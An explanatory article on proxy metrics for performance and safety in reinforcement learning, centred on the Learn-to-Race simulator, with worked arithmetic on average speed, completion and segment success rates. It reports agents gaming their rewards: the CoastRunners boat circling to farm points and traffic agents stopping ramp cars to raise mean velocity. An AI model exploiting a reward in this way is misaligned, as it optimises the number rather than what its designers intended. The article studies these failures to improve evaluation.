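# Proxy metrics for performance and safety in reinforcement learning evaluation

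## What is being measured, and why stand-ins are needed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers cannot directly measure how well the trained agent performs or how safe it is, so they report proxy metrics, which are numbers they can compute from a run and expect to rise and fall with the quality they care about.

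In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) trained agents to drive a simulated race car in the Learn-to-Race environment, using the view from a camera on the car. They reported average speed and episode completion percentage "as proxies for agent performance and safety, respectively". By calling these numbers proxies, they acknowledge that neither is the quality itself. To judge whether they are good proxies, a reader has to know what an episode is, what the agents learned to maximise, which events the simulator treats as failures, and what "performance" and "safety" mean independently of any metric.

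### Returns, costs and budgets

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from its observations. In the racing task, the observations are a camera image and the car's speed, and the actions are a steering angle and an acceleration. An episode is one run of the agent from a start state until an ending condition is met. At each step the agent receives a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

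Returns vary from episode to episode because starting positions, the environment and often the policy itself are partly random. Learning algorithms therefore try to raise the expected return, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. As Knox, Allievi and colleagues note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), nobody can observe that expectation. Even when everyone agrees on the reward, evaluators can only estimate the expected return by running some episodes and averaging their returns.

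Safety usually enters as a second running total. The agent incurs a cost whenever something unsafe happens, and the designer sets a cost budget for the episode. The standard mathematical model of a task without costs is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. For a single cost and an episode of *T* steps, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pose a problem that comes to this:

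$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, *x* the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *c* the cost and *d* the budget. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within the budget. An agent trained or controlled to respect such a limit is called a constrained agent.

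Suppose a car has two minutes on a track. It earns one point for every 100 metres and incurs one unit of cost each time it touches a wall, and the budget is an average of one touch per run. A cautious policy covers 3.8 km and touches a wall once every two runs, for a return of 38 and an expected cost of 0.5. A bold policy covers 5 km with three touches per run, for a return of 50 and a cost of 3. The bold policy has the higher return, but only the cautious policy is within budget. If the designer raises the budget to three, the bold policy becomes admissible and ranks first, although neither policy has changed. "Safe" in this framework means "within budget", and the designer chooses both the budget and the events that count against it.

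In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for research on safe exploration. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) still bases its overview of the field on that formalism.

### Reward, metric and target

People discussing what an agent is for tend to confuse the reward, the proxy metric and the target. The agent trains on the reward. The researcher reports the proxy metric after training. The target is the quality that the researcher, or whoever will rely on the agent, wants to know about.

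In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) wanted agents to achieve the shortest possible lap time in a racing video game. Lap time is available only once a lap, which is too seldom for a learning algorithm to identify which steering movements helped. They therefore used a stand-in as the training reward, course progress, which is the distance gained along the track's centreline since the previous step, and reported lap times as the result. Agents rewarded only for progress failed to brake for sharp bends and scraped along the walls. The researchers then tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall, but depending on its size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still. A penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed worked, and the resulting agents beat the fastest human lap in all three settings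 tested, two of which had more than 50,000 human competitors each.

For a time trial in a game, lap time is very nearly the target, so the metric is hard to fault. If the target changes to a policy fit for a real car, while the reward and metric stay the same, the metric no longer fits because lap time doesn't record contact with the walls. A car that scraped a barrier and still set a good time would count as a success.

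Evaluation becomes less reliable when the same number serves as both reward and metric. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score both as the reward and as a measure in an internal benchmark. They had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The researchers could detect the problem only by watching the boat or counting finished races, not from the score alone.

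A metric defined separately from the reward is a check on it, and Learn-to-Race's rules protect that check. According to the *Task Overview*, participants may change the reward function however they like, but may not change the tracking code in ways that affect when an episode ends or how laps are timed.

However, evaluating a policy by metrics other than the reward it was trained on can make poor results hard to interpret. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for autonomous driving. Of the ten papers they studied most closely, eight rewarded both outcomes and behaviour thought to lead to good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Most of the eight compared policies by metrics other than return. If such a policy collides often, the reader cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or maximised a bad one. The second explanation is plausible,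 because seven of the nine reward functions for which the comparison was feasible ranked a drive that ends in a crash halfway above leaving the car parked.

The reward and the measure used to evaluate the agent are also not fully separate in practice. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. Whatever measure they used to judge the driving had therefore shaped the reward.

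Chen and colleagues trained racing agents with a reward that was a weighted sum of a bonus for driving fast and a penalty for leaving the drivable area. They measured average speed and episode completion. The target was a car that laps quickly without any failure that would be catastrophic on a real circuit. Leaving the drivable area both incurs the penalty and ends the episode, so completion is a less independent check on the reward than it may seem.

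### Why nobody measures the target itself

Serious failures are rare in any agent worth testing. A policy that crashes on one lap in a thousand would complete fifty evaluation laps without a crash about 95 percent of the time, and would then look perfect. On the 3.8 km Thruxton circuit that Chen and colleagues used, it would crash once every 3,800 km on average. Observing rarer and more serious failures would take far more driving.

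Crashes are also expensive. Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022*, observe that teams racing full-size autonomous cars generally avoid learning the whole task end to end because infractions are costly, and instead build separate modules for perception, planning and control. *Learn 2 Rage* (2024), a paper by winners of that challenge, cites the high investment in racing vehicles as a reason to develop safe learning algorithms on a virtual track first. A simulated car can crash repeatedly, but the researcher is then counting simulated crashes, which are a further stand-in for real ones. Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of simulating, for example, interactions between people and AI systems would push training into the real world, where mistakes matter.

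No single quantity would measure safety even if crash data were plentiful and harmless to collect, as the measures used for road vehicles show. Miles per collision captures frequency but treats a dented bumper and a death alike. Miles per fatality accounts for severity but leaves far fewer events to count. California also requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement means that the autonomous mode switched off or the safety driver took control. This measure captures some dangers that never became collisions, but it also depends on the safety driver's behavior. Knox and colleagues point out that drivers' preferences about when to intervene can lower miles per disengagement while raising miles per collision.

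The cost functions of research benchmarks involve the same choices. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, some costs are either on or off, such as for exceeding a speed limit or leaving a permitted region. Others grow with the size of the violation, such as how far the agent has gone into a hazardous area. An on-off cost for collisions records that the agent hit something but not how hard.

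Safety measurements also depend on when violations are counted. A policy that is safe at the end of training may have crashed thousands of times on the way, which is harmless in a simulator but intolerable on a road. Vignola and colleagues therefore require the cost constraint to hold for the policy used in every episode of learning, not just the last. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) introduces a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps during training, to distinguish prolonged violations from occasional ones. Chen and colleagues measured completion in evaluation laps run every 5,000 training steps, from a fixed starting point and with the policy's randomness switched off. Their figures show how safely the agent could drive at each stage, but do not count the infractions it committed while learning.

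### The Learn-to-Race environment

In *Learn-to-Race*, Herman, Francis and colleagues (2021) released the environment together with the Arrival simulator it runs on. The simulator models a full-size race car and had already been used in Roborace, a competition for real self-driving race cars. It reproduces three real tracks: Thruxton and Anglesey in the United Kingdom for training, and the North Road track at Las Vegas Motor Speedway for testing. Agents get an hour of practice on the test track before the evaluation, much as a human driver would before a race.

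An episode ends when one of these things happens:

- at least two wheels leave the drivable area;
- the car collides with an object;
- the car makes too little progress, for instance because it is stuck;
- the car finishes the required laps.

Learn-to-Race classes putting one wheel over the edge of the track as unsafe, but this does not end the episode. The progress rule matters because a stationary car never leaves the track. One of Herman and colleagues' baseline agents learned to stop about a third of the way round the Las Vegas circuit to avoid going out of bounds.

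The original task defined seven metrics:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Episode completion percentage | Share of the episode's distance covered before it ends |
| Episode duration | Length of the episode, in seconds |
| Average adjusted track speed | Average speed in km/h, adjusted for environmental conditions |
| Average displacement error | Average distance from the track's centreline, in metres |
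| Trajectory admissibility | One minus the square root of the share of time spent with exactly one wheel off the drivable area |
| Trajectory efficiency | Curvature of the track divided by curvature of the car's path |
| Movement smoothness | Score for how smoothly the car's acceleration changes, based on jerk |

The length of an "episode" varies between papers, which can greatly change what a completion percentage means. Herman and colleagues defined an episode as three laps from a standing start, whereas Chen and colleagues used one lap. Herman and colleagues' learning agent completed 31.1 percent of an episode on Thruxton, or about 93 percent of one lap.

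### Safety critics and safety controllers

Chen and colleagues proposed an agent with its own measure of safety, a function called the safety critic that scores how safe a given state and action are. One of the agent's two policies drives for speed and proposes an action at each step. If the critic's score for that proposal falls below a threshold, called the safety margin, the other policy, called the safety controller, chooses the action instead.

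The critic's score is roughly the closest the car will come to the edge of the road if it takes the proposed action now and then drives as safely as possible. The car's current distance from the edge would be a poor substitute, because a car in the middle of the track should still score low if it is heading into a sharp bend too fast to brake in time. Chen and colleagues set the margin for their learned critic at 3 metres, about the length of the car.

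Unlike the constrained problem set out earlier, this arrangement has no budget *d* for occasional infractions, so the score must stay above the margin in every state. In theory, a car that starts from a safe state and follows an exact critic never leaves the road. But the racing agent's critic is a neural network that only approximates the exact function, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the guarantee. A high score from the critic is therefore another stand-in for safety, and the agent also needs to be checked with a measure that does not come from the critic.

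## Average track speed as a measure of performance

Average track speed is the distance a car travels divided by the time it takes. Francis and colleagues define it this way in the rules for the 2022 Learn-to-Race challenge and describe it as a proxy for performance. It takes little computation, and every episode yields a value, including one that ends when the car hits a wall after ten seconds. Most of the difficulties with the metric come from such unfinished episodes.

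### What the formula weights

Suppose a car covers a track in pieces, driving a distance *dᵢ* at speed *vᵢ*, so that each piece takes a time *tᵢ = dᵢ/vᵢ*. Its average speed is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i t_i} = \frac{\sum_i v_i t_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

Average track speed weights each speed by the time the car spends at it, not by the distance it covers. A car that drives half the distance at 50 km/h and half at 150 km/h averages 75 km/h rather than 100, because it spends three quarters of its time in the slow half. Driving the slow half 20 percent faster would raise the average to about 86 km/h, while driving the fast half 20 percent faster would raise it only to about 78 km/h. This weighting suits racing because a car has the most time to gain in slow corners.

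For completed laps of a fixed length, average speed is that length divided by the lap time, so the two measures rank agents identically. The rankings can differ if average speed is calculated from the length of the path each car drives. A car that drives a 3.9 km path around a 3.8 km circuit in 90 seconds averages 156.0 km/h. A second car that drives a 3.8 km path finishes sooner, in 88 seconds, but has a lower average speed of 155.5 km/h.

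In Francis and colleagues' formula, "total distance traveled" could mean the length of the car's own path or the distance along the track's centreline. Herman and colleagues' results, published with the original environment, hint that it means the car's own path. Multiplying speed by duration gives 11.2 km for three laps of Thruxton by human players, against 11.3 km for a controller that followed the centreline. At Las Vegas, the human distance is about 2 percent shorter than the three-lap distance implied by the controller's results. Humans cut corners, which would explain both gaps, although neither gap is larger than the spread in the human speeds. An effect of this size could only change the ranking of agents whose average speeds are nearly equal.

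The distinction also matters when speed is part of the reward. *Solving Learn-to-Race Autonomous Racing Challenge by Planning in Latent Space* (Beohar, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) describes the environment's reward as proportional to the car's speed at each time step, with a penalty for leaving the road. Speed added up over time is distance, so every car that finishes a lap collects about the same total reward however long it takes, and a car that weaves collects slightly more. This does not hold for algorithms that give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, as most do. Beohar and colleagues tried several standard reinforcement learning algorithms and found that they either took a lot of resources to train or were slow because they zig-zagged. They do not attribute the zig-zagging to the reward, but a reward of this form does not directly discourage it.

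Crashes also affect lap time and average speed differently. A crashed lap has no lap time, so average lap time excludes it. Average speed can include crashed laps, but they distort it. *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a baseline agent with one trained by a trajectory-aided method, both limited to 6 m/s. The baseline had slightly lower lap times but completed significantly fewer laps. Its average lap time can cover only the laps it completed, which may have been its luckier or easier ones.

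### What "adjusted" was meant to cover

The word "adjusted" in Learn-to-Race's name for the metric refers to environmental conditions. Herman and colleagues wrote that the metrics might include adjustments for wheel slippage and weather "as the task matures". In 2022, Francis and colleagues still treated the adjusted speed as distance divided by time, with no adjustment. Herman and colleagues' own figures also fit this unadjusted formula closely.

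A reader can ignore the word "adjusted", but speeds from wet and dry tracks may not be comparable. Researchers can change the conditions and report each result separately. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to study how its racing policy behaves on a different type of track and with different tyres.

### How an unfinished lap distorts the average

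A car that accelerates from a standstill at 5 m/s² reaches 50 m/s (180 km/h) after 10 seconds and 250 metres. If it crashes at that point, its average speed is 90 km/h. If it instead holds 50 m/s for the rest of a 3.8 km lap, it needs another 71 seconds and averages about 169 km/h. The averages differ even though the driving was identical up to the crash, because the acceleration from a standstill takes up all of the first run but only a small part of the second.

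A crash lowers the score by an amount that depends on where it happens, not on how severe it is. If the same car had crashed after 2 km, it would have averaged 160 km/h, only 9 km/h less than for the full lap. The standing start also affects comparisons between papers that use episodes of different lengths. Over three laps, the same car would average 176 km/h.

The bias reverses when the slow corners come after the crash. Suppose a good driver can take the first 3 km of a circuit at 180 km/h but must slow to 60 km/h for the last 800 metres. A complete lap takes 108 seconds, at an average of 127 km/h. A car that drives the first 3 km at the same speed and then crashes at the first slow corner averages 180 km/h, so it scores much higher than the car that finishes the lap.

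Learn-to-Race's documentation includes a warning of this kind only for trajectory efficiency, the metric based on curvature, because a partial run may leave out the most curved parts of the track. In their results tables, Herman and colleagues put asterisks beside trajectory efficiency figures that incomplete episodes may make misleading, but not beside average speeds, which have the same weakness.

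Average speed is also a problem when a car stops, because it then depends partly on how long the simulator keeps running before ending the episode. Herman and colleagues' learning agent stopped about a third of the way round the Las Vegas circuit, where its listed speed is 22.1 km/h. It covered roughly 675 metres in 110 seconds, including some time standing still before the episode ended for lack of progress.

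Because the bias can go in either direction, no fixed correction will remove it. Researchers could time both cars over the stretch of track that both completed, or compare speeds only between agents that finish. The 2022 challenge instead restarts a failed car from a standstill at the next segment of track. The average then covers more of the circuit, but each failure adds a standing start and leaves out the rest of the failed segment. One entry failed half its segments at Thruxton and still averaged 117.9 km/h.

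### The Learn-to-Race baselines

Herman and colleagues tested four kinds of driver at Thruxton, averaging each metric over three consecutive episodes of three laps:

| Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Episode completed | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 171.2 | 100% | 235.8 |
| Model-based controller | 45.1 | 100% | 904.2 |
| Learning agent | 50.5 | 31.1% | 251.2 |
| Random actions | 11.9 | 0.5% | 14.0 |

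The human figure is a reasonable reference for good driving. The players practised until their lap times settled, and Herman and colleagues then averaged each player's best three laps. The players estimated that they were within 10 percent of the best possible lap time.

The learning agent averaged 50.5 km/h and the controller 45.1, but this difference does not show that the agent drove better. The controller plans a few steps ahead using a mathematical model of the car, and its designers set it to follow the centreline at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). They chose this speed because they were using the controller to record demonstrations, and slower driving is easier for other agents to learn from. The controller's average speed therefore reflects that setting, and how fast it could have lapped Thruxton is unknown.

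The agent's average speed comes from less than one lap. After more than a million training steps, the agent still failed at what Herman and colleagues call a "challenging speed trap near the finish line". The controller got through that section three times per episode, but the agent's average includes no successful pass through it.

Herman and colleagues concluded that the agent showed better control in training than the controller did, because it stayed closer to the centreline and accelerated more smoothly. But those averages come from an incomplete lap, and the researchers had given the agent a bonus for staying near the centre. The human experts strayed furthest from the centreline, by an average of 2.4 metres against the agent's 0.5, because a fast line cuts across corners.

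Speeds from different tracks are also hard to compare. Beohar and colleagues' agent averaged 112.4 km/h at Thruxton, 90.3 km/h at Anglesey and 73.2 km/h at Las Vegas, the unseen test track, without a failure on any of them. Most of the 35 percent drop from Thruxton to Las Vegas reflects the circuit, since Herman and colleagues' human experts also slowed by 33 percent, from 171.2 to 114.2 km/h. The agent drove at about 66 percent of human speed at Thruxton and 64 percent at Las Vegas. That difference is small, and the agent's Las Vegas figure is a single leaderboard score, so it is weak evidence of a failure to adapt.

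The measured gap between agents and humans also depends on which human speed is used. The best challenge entry averaged 152 km/h at Thruxton, and Francis and colleagues illustrate its gap to humans by citing a speed record of 237 km/h at the circuit. The entry is 36 percent slower than that record and 11 percent slower than the human players in the simulator. The comparison with the players is more informative because they drove the same simulated track.

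### A consistency check

Results tables often list completion, duration and speed side by side, and any two of these should roughly determine the third. If *C* is the fraction of the episode completed, *L* the full length of the episode and *T* its duration, then

$$\bar{v} \approx \frac{C \times L}{T}$$

For three laps of 3.8 km, Herman and colleagues' Thruxton results imply average speeds of 174 km/h for the humans, 45.4 km/h for the controller and 50.8 km/h for the learning agent, all within 2 percent of the listed speeds. The random agent's implied speed of 14.7 km/h is further from its listed 11.9 km/h, but rounding has a large effect when completion is half a percent.

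Suppose a table lists a human driver as completing one 3.8 km lap of Thruxton in 80 seconds, at an average speed of 80 km/h. The distance and time imply 171 km/h, so at least one entry must be wrong. A mix-up of units would not explain the gap, since 171 km/h is 47.5 metres per second or 106 miles per hour. An outside figure can help a reader decide which entry to doubt. Herman and colleagues' human experts took 235.8 seconds for three laps, or about 79 seconds a lap, so the time is plausible and the speed is more likely to be wrong.

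Correct figures can fail this check because researchers usually compute a speed for each episode and then average the speeds, rather than dividing average distance by average duration. Suppose the accelerating car crashes after 250 metres in one episode and finishes the lap in another. The average of its two speeds is 129 km/h, but its average distance divided by its average duration is 160 km/h. An agent with a mixture of early crashes and full laps can therefore show a large gap between the two figures.

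Averaging can't explain every gap, because when every lap is complete, the average of the individual speeds is never lower than the lap length divided by the average lap time. In the hypothetical table, averaging several complete laps could raise the listed speed slightly above 171 km/h, but it could not lower it to 80 km/h.

### When mean velocity replaces travel time

In the examples so far, average speed misleads the reader of a results table. It can do more damage as a training objective, because the agent then searches for ways to raise it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy, then evaluated them on a "true" reward that had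 not been used in training. They also varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

Pan and colleagues sorted the faulty rewards into three kinds. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalizing hard acceleration too little when the designer wants to limit emissions. A reward with an ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average velocity instead of average commute time to measure congestion. A reward with a scope error measures the right thing in too few places. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

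In the traffic tasks, the true objective was to keep both commute times and accelerations low. Pan and colleagues tried four proxies for it:

| Proxy reward | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Velocity in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
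| Velocity monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The velocity experiment took place on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most vehicles followed a standard model of human driving, in which they went as fast as they could but slowed when they got too close to the car in front. The agent controlled the acceleration of the autonomous vehicles, including those merging from the ramp. It received the position and velocity of each autonomous vehicle and of the vehicles directly ahead of and behind it.

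Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic on the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped their vehicles on the ramp and never merged. Cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging vehicles, so mean velocity rose. Mean commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Mean velocity and mean commute time can rise together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and all 21 travel at 72 km/h, each takes 50 seconds. If the ramp car stops instead, the other 20 can drive at 90 km/h and take 40 seconds each. Mean velocity, counting the stopped car as zero, rises to about 86 km/h. If the stopped car waits ten minutes, the mean commute also rises, to 67 seconds.

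The cause is the same arithmetic that separates 75 from 100 km/h in the two-speed example. Averaging speeds across vehicles gives a slow vehicle no extra weight for the time it loses. A stopped car adds only a zero to the average, whereas its travel time has no upper limit. A designer can safely use either average speed or travel time for one car on one completed lap, because each determines the other, but for a group of cars one measure can improve while the other worsens.

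Blocking was hard to predict from the behavior of small agents. Pan and colleagues observed a threshold in network size at which the agent switched from merging to blocking and true reward fell sharply. They call such switches phase transitions and found them in four of their nine cases. True reward fell in five of the nine. In one traffic experiment with the network size fixed, giving the agent finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. A researcher who validated mean velocity on a weak agent could therefore find that it fails on a stronger one.

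The velocity case was also the only one tested in which proxy and true reward were negatively correlated across runs. In most of the others, the proxy failed despite a positive correlation.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy that people had judged acceptable. For the velocity case they had 23 policies, seven of them problematic. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 percent. Watching where the ramp cars went was a far more reliable way to spot the problem.

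The damage depended on which average the agent was trained to raise, so the result is not evidence against using average speed in a time trial, where a lone race car has no other traffic to hold up. The car can score well without driving well mainly when an episode ends early or when it takes a path longer than the track.

### What recent racing papers report

Racing results from 2026 report average speed alongside other metrics or replace it with lap times. Wizwand's *Autonomous Racing on Berlin Tempelhof Airport Street Circuit (test)*, a leaderboard on a site that collects published benchmark results, lists average lap speed, lap time and two measures of time spent in an unsafe condition. The unsafe-time measures are named omega and beta, which suggests that they concern how fast the car rotates and how far it slides sideways. The leading method, TraD-RL, averages 39.79 m/s with a lap time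 of 58.83 seconds. Multiplying the two gives a lap length of 2.34 km, and the other three methods give between 2.31 and 2.40 km, so the reported speeds and lap times are consistent.

Speed and lap time rank the four methods on this leaderboard identically, so lap time confirms the speed ranking but adds little new information. The unsafe-time measures add more. PPO, a standard algorithm, is the slowest method, averaging 28.37 m/s, but it has the lowest score on both unsafe-time measures, with 1.86 on the beta measure against 4.61 for TraD-RL. A table of speeds alone would have ranked PPO last without showing the safety it gained by driving slowly.

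Results from February 2026 in Wizwand's *Autonomous Racing on Yas Marina F1TENTH racetrack (10 consecutive laps)* give the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum lap time over the ten laps, but not average speed. The fastest entry uses a learned policy to tune pure pursuit, a simple controller that steers towards a point further along a planned path. Its laps average 45.10 seconds and range only from 44.96 to 45.20. The range shows that the laps were consistent, which the mean alone would not, because an agent that alternated between fast and slow laps could have the same mean.

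This leaderboard also includes a slowed-down controller, like the one in Herman and colleagues' baselines. The slowest entry, a model-based controller averaging 64.01 seconds per lap, ran with its speed setting reduced by 10 percent. At the full setting it would take roughly 58 seconds if the car could still hold the track. That would still be much slower than the learned entry, so the reduced setting accounts for only part of the gap. Timing ten consecutive laps also removes much of the distortion from unfinished runs, since a car has to complete all ten to record a full set of times.

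## Episode completion as a measure of safety

Episode completion measures progress, and the rules for ending an episode connect it to safety. If an episode ends the first time the car leaves the track or hits something, a car that rarely does either will usually get further.

Completion is measured by degree, so it can separate weak agents that all fail to finish. The agents that the *Learn 2 Rage* team trained with modified rewards never got round the track without an infraction, so a count of finished laps would have scored them all zero. Distance driven still showed a small gain in validation runs when the team replaced the raw camera image with one that emphasised edges and motion, though the agent also drove more slowly.

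Distance covered measures how far a car drives safely only if every infraction ends the episode and nothing else ends it early. Neither condition fully holds in Learn-to-Race. A single wheel out of bounds does not end the episode, so a car can put a wheel over the edge at every corner and still score 100 percent. Lack of progress does end the episode, so a car that stops on the track gets a low score even if it never left the road.

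### Converting completion into an infraction rate

A completion percentage does not directly tell a reader how often the car fails. To estimate that, suppose infractions happen at random at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of driving *s* kilometres without an infraction is then e^(−λs). The car covers any given metre of the course only if it has survived up to that point, so the expected distance is the survival probability added up over every metre. Dividing by the course length *L* gives the expected completion:

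$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{1}{L}\int_0^L e^{-\lambda s}\,ds = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda L}}{\lambda L}$$

The probability of finishing the course is e^(−λL).

Chen and colleagues proposed an agent with a learned safety critic and safety controller. On average, it completed 79.9 percent of a 3.8 km lap of Thruxton. Under the constant-rate assumption, 80 percent completion implies about 0.46 infractions per lap (λL) and 0.12 per kilometre (λ), or one every 8 km. The chance of finishing a lap is then about 63 percent.

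The same driver would score only about 54 percent on an episode of three laps, and would finish all three a quarter of the time. A three-lap score from Herman and colleagues' original benchmark therefore looks much worse than a one-lap score from Chen and colleagues for the same quality of driving. The table converts several one-lap scores at Thruxton:

| Average one-lap completion | Distance per infraction | Chance of finishing a lap | Same driver over three laps | Standard deviation of one lap's score |
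|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 189 km | 98% | 97% | 8 points |
| 95% | 37 km | 90% | 86% | 18 points |
| 80% | 8.2 km | 63% | 54% | 31 points |
| 50% | 2.4 km | 20% | 21% | 35 points |

When average completion is close to 100 percent, the shortfall is about half the expected number of infractions per lap, so an average of 99 percent means about two infractions every hundred laps. Small differences between high scores also matter more than they seem to. Going from 95 to 99 percent cuts the infraction rate by a factor of five, while going from 50 to 80 percent cuts it by a factor of about three and a half.

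The last column of the table comes from the expected square of the completion score,

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{2\left(1-(1+\lambda L)\,e^{-\lambda L}\right)}{(\lambda L)^2}$$

minus the square of the expected score. For the 80 percent driver, the standard deviation of a single lap's score is 31 points. Most laps score exactly 100, and the rest end almost anywhere between 0 and 100. One lap therefore says little about how safe the driver is.

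### When one corner causes the failures

A constant infraction rate poorly describes an agent that fails because of one difficult corner. For example, the learning agent that Herman and colleagues tested at Thruxton failed near the finish line. Its completion score had a spread of 0.0 points over three episodes, so it was evidently failing at the same place every time. Infractions at a constant rate would have produced a standard deviation of about 28 points for a single episode.

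The agent covered about 93 percent of a lap but did not finish one in any of its three episodes. The conversion is badly wrong here, since 93 percent as a one-lap score would imply one infraction every 26 km and an 86 percent chance of finishing.

For a track with a single dangerous corner, a different formula applies. If the car fails at the corner with probability *p*, and the corner lies a fraction *a* of the way round the lap, then

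$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 1 - p\,(1-a)$$

A car that fails half the time at a corner 93 percent of the way round will average 96.5 percent completion. If the organisers moved the start line so that the same corner came 10 percent of the way round, the average would fall to 55 percent, even though the car would be just as dangerous. Starting each evaluation lap at a random point would average out this effect, but Chen and colleagues used random starting points only in training.

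With a fixed start and the policy's randomness switched off, repeated laps by one trained agent were probably similar. The 80 percent average covers five training runs with different seeds, and its spread of 23 points may mostly reflect differences between those runs. "One infraction every 8 km" then summarizes five agents, some of which may finish every lap and others none.

Herman and colleagues' model-based controller fits the idea of a rate better. At Las Vegas it completed 69.5 percent of three laps on average, or a little over two laps, so it usually failed at a point it had already passed safely. The same controller completed every lap at Thruxton, so a completion score from one track cannot be assumed to hold on another.

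### Segment success rate

Francis and colleagues replaced completion with segment success rate as the proxy for safety in the 2022 challenge. They had found that completion varied widely, which they attributed to the length of a lap. For comparison, they note that the original benchmark for CARLA, a widely used urban driving simulator, has only 4.3 km of drivable road, not much more than one lap of Thruxton.

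The new metric divides the track into a fixed number of segments. A car that fails in one segment restarts from a standstill at the beginning of the next, while a car that completes a segment carries its speed into the next one. Francis and colleagues give two equations:

$$\text{Success rate} = \frac{\text{Completed segments}}{\text{Total segments}} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{Success rate} + \frac{\text{Safety infractions}}{\text{Total segments}} = 100\%$$

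If the car restarts after a failure, its score no longer depends on where the lap starts. On a track with ten segments and one dangerous corner, a car that fails at that corner half the time will complete an average of 95 percent of the segments, wherever the corner is. Evaluators can also see whether the car has trouble on the rest of the lap.

Success rate varies less than completion from lap to lap, but one lap's success rate separates drivers only somewhat better. Every success rate on the Thruxton leaderboard is a multiple of 10 percent, which suggests ten segments. If so, the driver that averages 80 percent completion would have an average success rate of about 95 percent, and the standard deviation of one lap's score would fall from 31 points to about 7. But the differences between drivers also shrink. Doubling the infraction rate lowers average completion from 80 to 65 percent, about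 half a standard deviation, and lowers the success rate from 95 to 91 percent, about two thirds of a standard deviation.

The size of the segments also affects the score. One infraction lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points on a track with ten segments but only 5 on a track with twenty, so success rates from tracks divided differently are not comparable. Restarts also make the task easier in some places, because the car skips the rest of the failed segment, including any further hazards, and reaches the next corner below racing speed.

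Slow driving is another way to raise the score. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the challenge, set a maximum episode length based on an average speed of 30 km/h, to stop participants from "achieving a high success rate by driving very slowly". This allows 456 seconds for a lap of Thruxton. Slow entries can still score well under this limit. One entry at Las Vegas had a perfect success rate at an average of 30.4 km/h, about a third of the speed of the fastest entry.

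### Infraction counts that do not fit the equation

According to the second equation, entries with equal success rates on the same track should have equal numbers of infractions. The published results for Thruxton do not follow this rule. Assuming ten segments, the single-camera leaderboard compares with the equation as follows:

| Success rate | Infractions implied | Infractions listed for each entry |
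|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 70% | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 4 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 for all twelve entries |

Only two of the eleven imperfect entries fit. No number of segments, ten or otherwise, would make all eleven fit, because the four entries at 70 percent have three different infraction counts. Francis and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch.

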